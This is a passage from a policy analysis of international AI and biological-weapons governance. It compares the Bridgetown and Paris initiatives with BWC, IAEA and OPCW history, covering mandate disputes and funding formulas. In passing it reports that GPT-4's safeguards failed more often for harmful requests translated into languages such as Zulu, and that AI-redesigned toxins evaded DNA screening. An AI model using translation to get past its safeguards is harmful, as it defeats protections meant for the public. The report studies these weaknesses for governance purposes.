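Whether the framework leads to an agency or substitutes for one depends mostly on who does the "independent and credible oversight". If national institutes do it, each country will check itself. If states give the job to an international secretariat with members and a budget, they will have founded a small agency, whatever they call it. Gill's description suggests national institutes will do it, so for the next few years the framework looks more like a substitute.

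No one has taken responsibility for the proposal, either. The summit's declaration is a political appeal from the hosts, with no firm funding, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that Guterres, who is about to leave office, said he would recommend that his successor pay particular attention to control of AI. The 2027 dialogue would be an obvious place to negotiate the text, because under the August 2025 resolution the dialogue's co-chairs must already seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for AI governance.

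### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Security came out of Macron's summit, two weeks before Bridgetown. Companies and governments signed the same text.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models, using the network of safety institutes. The tests should focus particularly on cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical misuse. Non-sensitive results would go into a public repository in a standard format. Signatories would also strengthen early warning of serious incidents and study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

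Developers promise to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to have ways of shutting those systems down. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

This is more concrete than the Bridgetown text and closer to the people who can test models, but it is weaker on accountability. The French presidency's statement set no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews noted, so a company that broke its promise would answer to nobody under the call. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that market access should depend on accepting the principles. That would give the call real force only if the EU or another large market wrote it into law.

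The two initiatives overlap on evaluation, incident reporting and common standards. The most sensible arrangement would be for the institutes to develop the tests under the Paris Call, and for the UN to bring the remaining countries into the framework. Otherwise a developer could face two sets of questions about the same model, and would prefer the easier one.

### Would one central body be better?

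Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp set out the main considerations in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). Two of these considerations favour a central body. It would have more political weight, as the World Trade Organization does when other treaties touch on trade, and it would be cheaper to run and easier to attend.

Attendance matters a great deal to small countries, but a ministry with two officials working on AI cannot follow the ITU, UNESCO, the OECD, the July dialogue and a series of summits. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that countries in Africa and the wider Global South should insist on a strong UN role, because most of them use frontier models made elsewhere and may bear a disproportionate share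 of the harm.

Two other considerations count against centralization. A single institution may be slow to create and hard to change. It also faces a trade-off between breadth and depth, because strict rules put states off joining and rules that every state accepts tend to be weak. The last two considerations, policy coordination and states' freedom to choose between forums, depend on how well states design the body. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They advised governments to watch whether the scattered institutions were organizing themselves or failing.

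Other scholars are more comfortable with having many separate institutions. Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of institutions that overlap on one subject with none in charge of the rest. In a 2011 paper on climate change, Robert Keohane and David Victor argued that a regime complex could be more flexible than a single comprehensive treaty and adapt better over time. If one forum is deadlocked, governments can carry on in another. In the 1990s, for example, a group of states gave up on banning anti-personnel mines in talks that required consensus, and negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 separately. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, but most countries did.

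The standard reply is that states able to choose their forum will choose the least demanding one. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs went further in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), arguing that fragmentation mainly serves powerful states, which can split a subject into narrow agreements, negotiate them at one-off meetings, avoid creating independent secretariats, and move to another forum when weaker states start to get their way.

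Much of this also happens in AI. The United States rejects the UN panel, but its treasury secretary took part in the Paris meeting and its president prefers to deal with Xi directly. Russia promotes the General Assembly, where it can win votes, and belongs to neither the OECD nor the institutes' network. China has announced an organization of its own. Each prefers the forum where it has the most influence, which is not always the one with the weakest rules. In the 1980s rich countries wanted stronger rules on intellectual property, and they got them by moving the talks from a UN agency into trade negotiations.

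The evidence of self-organization is mixed. The Paris Call uses the existing network instead of creating a new one, and three UN bodies share the dialogue's secretariat. But two calls for common evaluation appeared within two weeks of each other, with different signatories and nobody responsible for reconciling them.

A new agency need not absorb everything to fix this. Scientific assessment should probably stay separate, since researchers will speak more freely if they do not work for the inspectorate whose methods they may have to criticize. Technical standards could stay with the standards bodies, which already have the engineers. Incident reporting and access to models suffer most from being scattered. A warning is useful only if it reaches every country at risk, and no voluntary forum can require access to models.

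### An AI model that helps design a virus

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a Californian research centre, reported that AI models had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of about 300 designs produced working viruses. The team had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data.

Suppose a less careful customer in one country uses an American company's model to redesign a virus so that it spreads more easily between people. The customer has a file on a laptop and has not ordered any DNA. A week later, the company's monitoring software flags the conversation.

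| Body | Why it could claim the case | Where its role stops |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | The model may have passed its members' tests | Members depend on the developer for access |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Misuse of AI is within its subject | It can publish a brief, but only on non-military AI |
| OECD | It tracks AI incidents | It may not hear of a case that stays secret |
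| BWC's states parties | The virus would be a weapon if someone made it to cause harm | They have no inspectors; the ISU cannot investigate |
| Security Council's 1540 Committee | States must keep biological weapons from non-state groups | It reviews national laws and does not investigate people |
| WHO | The virus could cause an epidemic | Governments must report disease events, and nobody is ill |
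| Secretary-General's Mechanism | It investigates biological weapons | It acts only after alleged use |
| IBBIS | Its software checks DNA orders | It cannot make a supplier use the software |

The biological bodies deal with laboratories, pathogens and patients, and this case does not yet involve any of them. Article IV of the BWC requires each state party to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory, so the customer's government should act, but it may not know about the file. The company might tell the US government, which has no clear international duty to pass the warning on.

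DNA screening is the next obstacle, and AI can weaken it. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins had evaded the screening software that DNA suppliers use. Most suppliers installed a patch that caught all but about 3 per cent of the most dangerous designs. If a supplier then filled such an order, the first international body with a clear duty to respond might be WHO, after the first patient fell ill. In October 2026 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to 3, with the United States against, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus* (2026).

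No single body on the list can require the developer to hand over its records, check whether the model would help other customers in the same way, suspend access to it, and warn every country where it is on sale. The US government could do most of this, and the European Commission could restrict the model in Europe. Other governments would have to rely on them, or on Mottley's suggestion in Bridgetown that models should be sold only on the condition that the country buying one can cut it off. That would prevent the model from helping another customer in Barbados, but the file would still exist.

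If states created both an AI agency and a biological one, each could reasonably claim this case. The easiest division would give the AI agency the model and the biological agency the virus. The AI agency would get the records, have the model tested again and alert governments. The biological agency would judge how dangerous the design was and help the customer's country search for any physical work. Its experts would have to judge mostly from the file, because making the virus to test it would create the danger they were trying to prevent.

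The biological and AI agencies would need an agreement on which of them leads, like the one between the UN and the OPCW on chemical attacks outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. When a model failed a biological test, they would also need a secure way to share the details with very few people. A public repository like the one in the Paris Call could record the failure, but publishing the details would show others what to ask the model for. The BWC's proposed scientific bodies would be a poor place to send the details, since every state party could have an expert there.

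None of this would work well if the developer had released the model for anyone to download. The developer would be unable to flag conversations or suspend access, and an agency could only warn governments and DNA suppliers about what the model can do.

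## Disputes over mandate: spreading a technology and controlling it

Some governments mainly want an agency for biology or AI to keep the technology from causing harm, while others mainly want it to give them a share of the technology. Most agencies for dual-use technology try to satisfy both groups through a bargain in which a state accepts limits and inspections in return for help with peaceful uses. This has worked tolerably well for nuclear power. In biology, disputes over the bargain helped prevent the creation of the only full agency that the BWC's parties have negotiated.

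### The nuclear bargain

Article II of the IAEA Statute gives the agency both tasks. It must seek to spread the benefits of atomic energy, and must ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not serve any military purpose. Articles XI and XII set out the exchange:

1. A member asks the agency for help with a civil project, such as nuclear material or equipment.
2. The Board considers whether the project is sound and safe, taking the needs of poorer regions into account.
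3. The member signs an agreement in which it promises not to use the help for military purposes and accepts safeguards on the project.
4. Inspectors may visit any place, and see any data or person, that they need to account for the material.
5. If the state breaks the agreement and does not put things right, the agency can stop its help and take back what it supplied.

The NPT extended this bargain in 1970 by pairing its safeguards with a promise by all members to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of nuclear equipment and knowledge.

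Giving one agency the tasks of both spreading a technology and controlling it attracts members. A country without a reactor has little reason to join an inspectorate, but it may well join an agency that helps it treat cancer with radiation. It then accepts the rules before it has any nuclear activity to conceal. The help also makes inspection easier, because the agency can examine a plant's design before anyone builds it.

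However, an agency that counts new reactors among its successes may be slow to call one dangerous. The United States had this problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate body.

Helping countries use a technology peacefully can also give them the means to make weapons. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada had supplied the reactor directly, without IAEA inspections, so the case is at least as strong an argument for requiring inspections as for refusing help.

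The threat to withdraw help has not been very effective. In 2007 the IAEA's Board cut back about 20 technical projects in Iran, but Iran kept enriching uranium. Offering help seems to work better for persuading states to join than for stopping a member that is determined to break the rules.

### Half a bargain in biology

Article X of the BWC, the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes, caused little argument at first. In *BWC Article X*, Shearer and colleagues trace it to a 1971 Soviet-bloc draft that largely copied the NPT's wording. Non-aligned countries added a duty to cooperate in developing and applying biological discoveries. The article gave states that had never wanted biological weapons a reason to join.

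The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention copied the right to exchange technology from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but not the inspections that came with it. When negotiations on inspections began in 1995, exporting countries could not offer access to technology as a reward for accepting them, because every party already had a right to it. Developing countries could reply that the exporters had never honoured their original promise and were now asking for more.

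A biological agency would also have less to offer than a nuclear one. Only a few governments could supply a reactor or enriched uranium, but many companies sell fermenters. A laboratory can also grow a large culture from a small sample, so an agency could hardly take such help back.

### The draft protocol of 2001

By 2001 the negotiators' working text had reached 343 pages and was full of disputed passages. Their Hungarian chair, Tibor Tóth, replaced it with a 218-page compromise known as the composite text. It would have created an organization, which delegates called the OPBW, with a conference, an executive council and a technical secretariat, much like the OPCW.

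The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text on 25 July 2001 in a speech that the State Department published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). The table lists the main elements of the negotiations alongside his objections.

| Element | How it would have worked | US objection |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | States list certain facilities and activities, including biodefence and work with listed pathogens | Thousands of American sites, perhaps tens of thousands, are relevant, and the list keeps changing |
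| Transparency visits | Inspectors regularly visit a random selection of declared facilities | Visits could expose trade secrets and would almost never catch a cheat |
| Investigations | After an accusation, inspectors examine a suspicious outbreak or a suspected facility | Some states were trying to restrict investigations of outbreaks |
| Cooperation | A committee promotes and reviews peaceful exchange | The BWC is "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty" |
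| Export controls | States regulate transfers; some delegations also wanted a way to challenge refusals | Some states wanted existing export control groups dissolved |
| The OPBW | A permanent organization runs the system | It would compete with existing organizations and could make them less effective |

Mahley's main argument was that the chemical model does not fit biology. Only a limited number of recognizable plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, so an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. The list of facilities to visit would therefore be almost random, and the organization would visit a random sample of them, mostly in the countries least likely to cheat.

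Mahley added that US officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. That conclusion was too strong, since UNSCOM did expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. But UNSCOM's inspectors had powers that inspectors on routine visits would lack, so Mahley's doubts about routine visits were more reasonable.

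He complained that visits were too weak to catch a cheat but intrusive enough to harm an honest company. Both can be true, because the layout of a production line may reveal how a company keeps its costs down without revealing what anyone intends to do with the product. Tighter confidentiality rules might have reduced the harm, but the United States said it could not support the text "even with changes".

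Biodefence was more sensitive. Mahley said the United States had the most extensive programme of any participant and therefore the most to lose. Six weeks later, *The New York Times* reported on secret American projects that included building a model of a germ bomb and a small production plant made from commercial parts. Officials described the work as defensive, but because its legality under the ban depended on its purpose, other governments would have had questions about it.

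### The replies, and the other states' reservations

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, answered the speech point by point. They saw the protocol as one part of a "web of deterrence", alongside export controls, medical and military preparation, and a firm response to any use. No part has to catch every cheat if together they make a weapons programme look risky and unrewarding. They also argued that several of the American concerns had no basis in the composite text. On export controls, Mahley did quote other delegations' demands rather than the text.

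Pearson and his co-authors also counted working papers and found that the United States had submitted about 16 of more than 450, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa. They saw no sign in these papers of constant dissatisfaction with the approach. That is fairly weak evidence, because a delegation can object in every meeting without writing a paper.

American officials disagreed about the draft protocol. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that a Bush administration review found 37 problems with it, and that Secretary of State Colin Powell claimed the Clinton administration would probably have come to the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy for President Clinton's National Security Council, replied that his administration would have "embraced" the protocol.

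Pearson and colleagues record that over 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part had supported the composite text in the two days before Mahley spoke. They supported it as the basis for a final decision, without necessarily accepting every clause. Developing countries wanted the cooperation committee to be able to prescribe new measures or judge whether states were honouring Article X, which had been a major obstacle to agreement on the committee. Some had called for an end to all restrictions on transfers between parties. Mahley quoted a delegation that wanted to delete the protection of trade secrets, and a demand that parties dissolve their separate export control groups once the protocol was in force.

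The main target was the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological goods. Its members were unlikely to give it up. The United States ended the talks, but they might have failed over export controls even if it had stayed. Afterwards the delegations could not agree on a report because they disagreed about whether it should blame the United States.

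### Transfers and sanctions in 2026

The same dispute has continued in the BWC working group. Exporting states insist on their sovereign right to refuse a transfer that might contribute to a weapon, as Article III requires. They do not want a committee reviewing their refusals, which may be based on intelligence they cannot share. Importing states reply that a refusal can deprive a hospital or vaccine factory of something it needs, and that they had no part in setting the criteria for refusals.

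Some of them also want limits on "unilateral coercive measures", mostly economic and trade sanctions. Shearer and colleagues report that Cuba, Iran and Venezuela are especially vocal and accuse the United States of breaching Article X. The accused governments say they do not restrict legitimate transfers and already provide a great deal of cooperation. It is hard to tell who is right. The 2011 review conference encouraged the parties to report on their cooperation every two years, but only 12 of them and the EU had done so by 2024.

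Sanctions also cover much more than biology. The US embargo on Cuba is older than the BWC, and no biological agency could lift it. An agency could more realistically help a company show that a shipment of laboratory equipment was for a civilian hospital.

In August 2026, Meyer, the working group's chair, took sanctions off the full meeting's agenda and asked India to consult on them. India and Norway then led the talks, and one of them described "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone", according to CBW Events. Delegations agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers only after rewriting it to recall what earlier review conferences had said, and they left one of its sub-paragraphs open.

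Repeating the wording of existing treaties may be enough to let a new agency operate, even though it does not settle the dispute. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars its members from keeping trade restrictions that are incompatible with their obligations under the treaty. The Australia Group has continued to coordinate export controls despite this provision, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has still been able to carry out inspections.

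### Why scientific advice has to wait for cooperation

The dispute is also why the working group's mechanisms for scientific advice and cooperation are negotiated together. Both need consensus, and if one were adopted first, the governments that wanted it would have less reason to agree to the other. Developing countries have waited fifty years for institutions to support Article X. Donors may not want to pay for cooperation without getting help in spotting dangerous developments.

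In 2024 Meyer proposed creating the two mechanisms together at a special conference, before the group turned to harder subjects. The plan seemed to have broad support that December, but it did not get consensus.

The cooperation mechanism has also become much weaker than the committee that developing countries sought in 2001. Most models now under discussion would have it arrange projects but not judge whether states comply with Article X or rule on refused transfers. Iran and the Non-Aligned Movement still promote versions of the original committee. Developing countries have given up so much that they would be unwise to let the scientific mechanism go ahead without the cooperation mechanism.

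There is a better reason to link the two. Littlewood and Lentzos suggest that the scientific body could identify a technology that would help implement the ban, and the cooperation fund could then pay for a trial. For example, a cheap test for an unusual infection would help a poor country's clinics and also make a covert attack easier to detect.

### The American doubts about binding rules

At the August session the United States also questioned references to "legally-binding" verification measures, although the working group's 2022 mandate already allows for them. CBW Events does not report the US reasons. Some of the 2001 objections probably still apply. The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and binding declarations could oblige the government to reveal biodefence sites that it can now leave out.

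American policy has changed over time, however. In January 2024 the United States proposed considering how to turn some of the BWC's voluntary declarations into yearly legal obligations. That November it and six allies, including Britain and Germany, submitted a paper on a possible BWC implementation organization. The organization would arrange familiarization visits to maximum-containment laboratories, give technical assistance and strengthen cooperation. It would therefore combine some disarmament and development work, which the United States had once objected to mixing. The administration that made these proposals was no longer in office by August 2026.

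China, Iran and Russia favour a single binding treaty, but they do not all want the same one, according to Littlewood and Lentzos. Iran cares most about technology transfer and sanctions, Russia wants lists of pathogens and equipment, and China would start by reviewing the work of the 1990s. American caution is also partly tactical, because binding language on verification could revive the demand for binding language on technology transfer.

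### What Bridgetown wanted from AI

In AI, the same division appears between the Finnish–Norwegian call and the Bridgetown summit. The call is mostly about control, but its signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". In the text on the Finnish president's website, they also ask governments to ensure that all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, but they do not offer this access in return for accepting control.

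Participants in Bridgetown were more specific about access. They proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, Xinhua reported. Prime Minister Mottley called for local infrastructure, more diverse data and training for workers, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. Guterres has proposed a fund to build such capacity, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges. The summit's declaration named no donors, as Berliner Zeitung pointed out.

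Some of these requests would also help control the technology. In WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), Guterres asks for help so that countries can test AI in their own conditions. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. The models' safeguards can also fail in such languages. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 answered harmful requests far more often when they were translated into languages such as Zulu.

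Testers who speak these languages could therefore find dangers that an institute in London or San Francisco would miss. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, similarly says in Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that risks arise not only at the frontier but wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions. An agency that trained local testers would both promote and control AI, with less of a conflict of interest than one that promotes nuclear reactors.

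### Could access to AI buy acceptance of control?

Nuclear help persuaded countries to accept inspections because few governments could supply it, recipients needed fuel for years afterwards, and inspectors could track the material. A finished AI model has none of these advantages once a country has a copy. The supplier cannot take it back, and no country will admit inspectors in exchange for a model when it can download capable ones for free.

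Access over the internet is different because the developer can end it. When Anthropic did so on the US government's orders in June 2026, other governments saw the danger of relying on such access. The IAEA has dealt with a similar fear about nuclear fuel by keeping a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019. Members can use it if their normal supply fails and they meet the agency's safeguards conditions.

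Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI. A few companies make the most advanced chips, which go out of date within years, so customers have to keep buying new ones. An agency could run one of the regional pools proposed in Bridgetown, require its users to accept testing, and cut off anyone who refused. This is conjecture, since the pools are only a proposal.

The United States planned something similar on its own in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let many countries double their quota of advanced chips by signing security agreements with Washington. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, just before companies had to comply, so nobody learned how many governments would have signed.

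Ownership is a further difficulty, because private companies own most frontier AI, whereas governments controlled nearly all nuclear material in 1957. A government could buy access for others or make it a condition of an export licence, but it cannot give away systems it does not own. Companies may also offer cheap access to win customers. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Bridgetown summit that AI needed to spread faster in the Global South. If developers compete to supply it without conditions, an agency will have little left to offer in exchange.

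Even a generous offer of computing power would mostly attract countries, such as Barbados and Kenya, that want it but are not building the most dangerous models. Their membership would give an agency more legitimacy and leave developers fewer places to escape regulation, but it would not give the agency access to laboratories in California or Beijing. Macron's proposal to make market access conditional is more promising, because access to customers might do more to persuade the governments and companies there. The proposal would reverse the nuclear bargain, with buyers setting conditions for sellers.

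The BWC's parties never tried making access conditional on inspection, so their experience doesn't show whether such a trade would work. Article X promised exchange without a condition or a way to measure whether states had kept the promise, and governments have argued about it ever since. The Finnish–Norwegian call promises access in equally open-ended terms and risks the same dispute. If its signatories draft a treaty, they would do better to follow Article XI of the IAEA Statute, which puts the help and the inspections in one agreement.

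## Who pays, and what control payment brings

An agency needs money for both help and inspections, and a government that supplies a fifth of its income can influence it whatever the voting rules are. That government's influence depends on whether it must pay or chooses to, and on whether other members could make up the difference if it stopped paying.

### How members divide a budget

Most treaty bodies calculate assessed contributions, the payments that members owe, from the UN's scale, which the General Assembly revises every three years. Rates are based on national income, with a discount for poorer countries, a minimum of 0.001 per cent and a maximum of 22 per cent. For 2025 to 2027, the United States' rate is the maximum 22 per cent and China's is 20.004 per cent.

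These rates add up to 100 per cent only if every UN member pays. An agency with fewer members has to scale them up:

*member's share = member's UN rate ÷ sum of all members' UN rates*

Suppose an agency has a budget of $10 million and every UN member except the United States joins. The members' rates add up to 78 per cent, so a state rated at 5 per cent pays 5/78 of the budget, or about $641,000 instead of $500,000. If China also stays out, the same state pays about $862,000, or 72 per cent more than if everyone joined.

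| State's UN rate | Every UN member joins | The United States stays out | The United States and China stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (United States) | $2,200,000 | – | – |
| 20.004% (China) | $2,000,400 | $2,564,615 | – |
| 5% | $500,000 | $641,026 | $862,128 |
| 0.001% (the minimum) | $100 | $128 | $172 |

Article VIII of Kazakhstan's *Possible elements of a Draft Statute of an International Agency* (2024) adopts this formula for the IABS. The agency could open with 65 members. If most of them were small and their UN rates added up to 20 per cent, each would pay five times its UN rate. Kazakhstan, rated at about 0.13 per cent, would pay about $65,000 of a $10 million budget, which it could easily afford. But a member rated at 5 per cent would pay a quarter of the budget and have more financial leverage than the United States has at the UN.

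The draft also sets no ceiling on a member's share. If the United States joined and China did not, the American share would rise to 27.5 per cent. The US Congress pressed for years to bring the country's UN rate down to 22 per cent and would be unlikely to accept a higher rate at a new agency. The conference of member states decides the scale, so it could add a ceiling, but the other members would then have to pay the difference.

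A member of the IABS would lose its vote once its unpaid dues reached the amount it had owed for the previous two full years. The conference could let it keep the vote if the reason for not paying was beyond its control. The UN has nearly the same rule. The United States, a large payer, came close to losing its General Assembly vote in 1999, then paid enough to keep it.

The effect of this penalty in the IABS would depend on how its conference makes contested decisions, which the draft leaves unclear. Losing the vote would matter little if a state could still block consensus without one. Otherwise, it would matter more than it does at the UN, where one vote in the Assembly rarely changes the outcome.

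### What the existing bodies cost

The ISU is tiny even by the standards of small international bodies.

| | Yearly budget from assessed contributions | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | A little over €400 million | About 2,500 |
| OPCW | About €82 million | About 500 |
| BWC meetings and the ISU | $1.4 million in 2020, probably more now | 4 |

The figure for the BWC comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who noted in *The Precipice* (2020) that an average McDonald's restaurant costs more to run than the BWC. Since then, the treaty's parties have added a fourth post and 15 days of working group meetings a year.

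CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024) reports that in December 2024 the US delegation to the BWC working group suggested that a lean BWC organization might cost about half as much as the OPCW, which would be some €41 million a year. With nearly universal membership, a state assessed at 5 per cent of the budget would pay roughly €2 million a year. Its share of the BWC's 2020 budget would have been about $70,000.

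Governments resist even much smaller increases. CBW Events' *A visit from the High Representative and a modest change of pace* (2025) reports that in December 2025 many delegations were already struggling to persuade their governments to pay more for the activities the working group was proposing. Sweden and Italy said in 2024 that they would prefer a small institution, comparing the choice to one between a Fiat Uno and a school bus.

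### When members do not pay

Late payment harms the BWC out of proportion to the sums involved, because UN rules generally prevent UNODA from committing money to the treaty's meetings before it arrives. In the years before 2018, shortfalls put meetings and the contracts of ISU staff at risk. In 2017, the first meeting of the expert group on autonomous weapons under the treaty on inhumane conventional weapons was cancelled because members had not paid.

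The BWC's parties responded in 2018 by creating a Working Capital Fund, a reserve that keeps activities going until dues arrive. CBW Events describes the problem as alleviated but not cured. The BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025 would go further:

- The review conference would adopt a budget for five years at a time, and states would get yearly invoices with a due date.
- The budget would include 5 per cent for unexpected costs.
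- The reserve would grow until it covered a full year of the treaty's costs.
- A state that had not met its financial commitments for three years in a row could get a payment plan.

These changes are sensible, but contributions to the reserve would remain voluntary, so the treaty would rely on donations to protect it when states do not pay what they owe. The draft also has no penalty for arrears, and taking away a state's vote would achieve little because the body never votes.

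The states parties have also largely stopped supervising the money. Their annual meeting is responsible for the budget but has not properly discussed it since the 2022 review conference. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) traces this to Russia, whose objections to how observers might take part have kept the meeting from adopting its rules of procedure. The same thing happened in December 2025. According to the BWC Meeting of States Parties, the chair drew attention to a report on the treaty's finances, but delegates could not agree on a programme of work and closed the three-day meeting on its first day. A government can therefore weaken financial oversight without withholding any money.

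The UN itself is much shorter of cash. In January 2026 Guterres warned governments that it could soon run out of money. Members had left a record $1.57 billion unpaid at the end of 2025, and the United States owed by far the most. The UN's rules made the shortage worse by requiring it to credit members for unspent money, including money it had never received. For 2026 the Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion and cut about 2,900 posts.

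The BWC's parties pay the ISU's salaries, so the shortage does not affect those directly. It matters more for the Secretary-General's Mechanism, whose roster UNODA has to maintain, and for any new office that governments want to place in the UN Secretariat.

The United States has also left some organizations. Its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, with about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid. WHO's members had already cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. Losing its largest funder leaves WHO with less to contribute when a biological agency asks for help with an outbreak. Earlier in January, President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more bodies, including the UN climate convention, but not the IAEA or the OPCW, so he evidently still sees some use in inspectorates.

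### The dispute over the cooperation fund

The BWC's parties have argued for years about who should fund its proposed cooperation mechanism, which would pay for projects in peaceful biology. India recalled in August 2026 that the discussion had begun with assessed contributions and moved to voluntary ones in search of consensus.

Voluntary and assessed funding each have a practical drawback. In December 2025 Canada and Sweden had instructions from their governments to accept only a voluntary fund, which would give influence to the states that contribute most. South Africa replied that its financial regulations made it hard to give voluntary money, though it could pay an assessed contribution. Assessed contributions would need a budget agreed by consensus, which would give influence to whichever state wanted to spend least. CBW Events expected the budget negotiations to be long and tedious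 and almost certainly to end in a low figure.

The October 2025 draft would create a voluntary trust fund, with a target set by the review conference. States could base their contributions on their UN rates. The IAEA also relies on voluntary contributions for its technical help, but it tells each member its share of the target. Together, members usually come close to meeting the target. A suggested share is harder to ignore than a general appeal, and the BWC's parties could add one without making payment compulsory.

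Under the draft, UN agencies, regional organizations, foundations, universities, charities and companies could also give money. The United States objected in August 2026 and wanted to keep square brackets around the words that allowed money from sources other than states parties. Everyone else who spoke in that debate wanted a wider pool of donors. CBW Events found the American concerns unclear and thought they might indicate a change of policy.

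The Netherlands took nearly the opposite position, arguing that the fund needed donors such as the EU and warning that it probably would not contribute on its own if the EU could not give. The EU is not a party to the BWC, but all its member states are. The EU already pays for a fellowship programme for young scientists from developing countries and paid for a regional workshop in Qatar in 2024, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

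One can reasonably argue for excluding some outside donors, because a company or foundation has no obligations under the treaty and may have a commercial interest in a project. That argument is hard to apply to the EU. A rule that admitted organizations whose members are all parties to the treaty, but excluded companies, would address the Dutch concern and part of any American one.

Under the October draft, large donors could also send observers to the Steering Group, which selects the projects. A government, UN agency or intergovernmental organization would have to give at least 10 per cent of the fund's target, and a foundation, university, charity or company would have to give 20 per cent. Observers could speak and submit papers but would not take part in decisions. If the target were $10 million for five years, a government could send an observer by giving $1 million and a company by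 giving $2 million.

In August, France and Sweden disagreed about what donors should be allowed to do. Delegates discussed letting donors submit papers without giving them a right to speak. India suggested keeping the Steering Group small by seating outside donors in the much larger Advisory Group instead. Canada and South Africa, who led the talks on the fund, proposed splitting the paragraph on contributions in two but did not get consensus. Some delegates wanted to rewrite the paragraph on the Steering Group from scratch. Canada and South Africa had no agreement to report when the session ended and planned to keep consulting until December.

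Under the October draft, donors would put their pledges in writing and could specify how the fund may spend the money. This clause may matter more than the argument over seats. A donor that pays only for laboratory training in one region has made the main decision before the Steering Group meets. Limiting such conditions, for example by requiring that half of each gift be free of them, would protect the group's independence more than taking away an observer's right to speak.

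Delegates have also disagreed about what recipients should pay. Supporters of a small contribution argue that governments look after a project better when they have put money into it. CBW Events reports that many others saw even a small payment as a barrier, and that some delegations wanted to exclude states in arrears. The IAEA asks governments for 5 per cent of the cost of their national projects and still has no shortage of applicants, so a low charge with exemptions for the poorest states seems workable. Excluding every state in arrears would mostly punish countries that need the help.

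The fund might also not raise any new money. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events suggests judging the mechanism by whether it brings in extra money, because otherwise it would only pass existing donations through another committee. He noticed that delegates rarely discussed how to attract it. Meyer had warned them a year earlier that without adequate resources they would be "setting the mechanisms up for failure".

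The states have been more careful about who pays for scientific advice. CBW Events reports that during the August 2025 talks, a question arose about whether experts would stay independent if assessed contributions did not cover their travel. In February 2026, delegations agreed that assessed contributions would fund the experts on the smaller scientific committee, while temporary groups on narrow questions could use a mix of assessed and voluntary money. Even if a government or employer that pays for an expert's travel gives no instructions, it may decline to pay again after an unwelcome finding.

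### Who pays for AI institutions

The UN's scientific panel on AI has less secure funding than that committee would have. The Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue "within existing resources" and allowed donors to help, so the Secretariat has to cover staff and meeting costs from a budget that governments have just cut. If it cannot, the panel has to rely on donors, and the governments and companies most able to pay are often the ones with the strongest views on AI.

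The panel's yearly report probably costs very little compared with an inspectorate, so governments could remove this risk by giving the report its own small budget line. The obstacle is political, since the United States voted against the panel's membership and would owe 22 per cent of any increase.

Helping countries build their own AI capacity would cost far more. Berliner Zeitung reports that Guterres's proposed fund has a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges. That is nearly as much as the UN's whole regular budget for 2026, and the Bridgetown declaration named no donors. WAM reports that a UN-supported network for building AI capacity already has 27 centres in five regions, so the fund would have existing centres to send money to.

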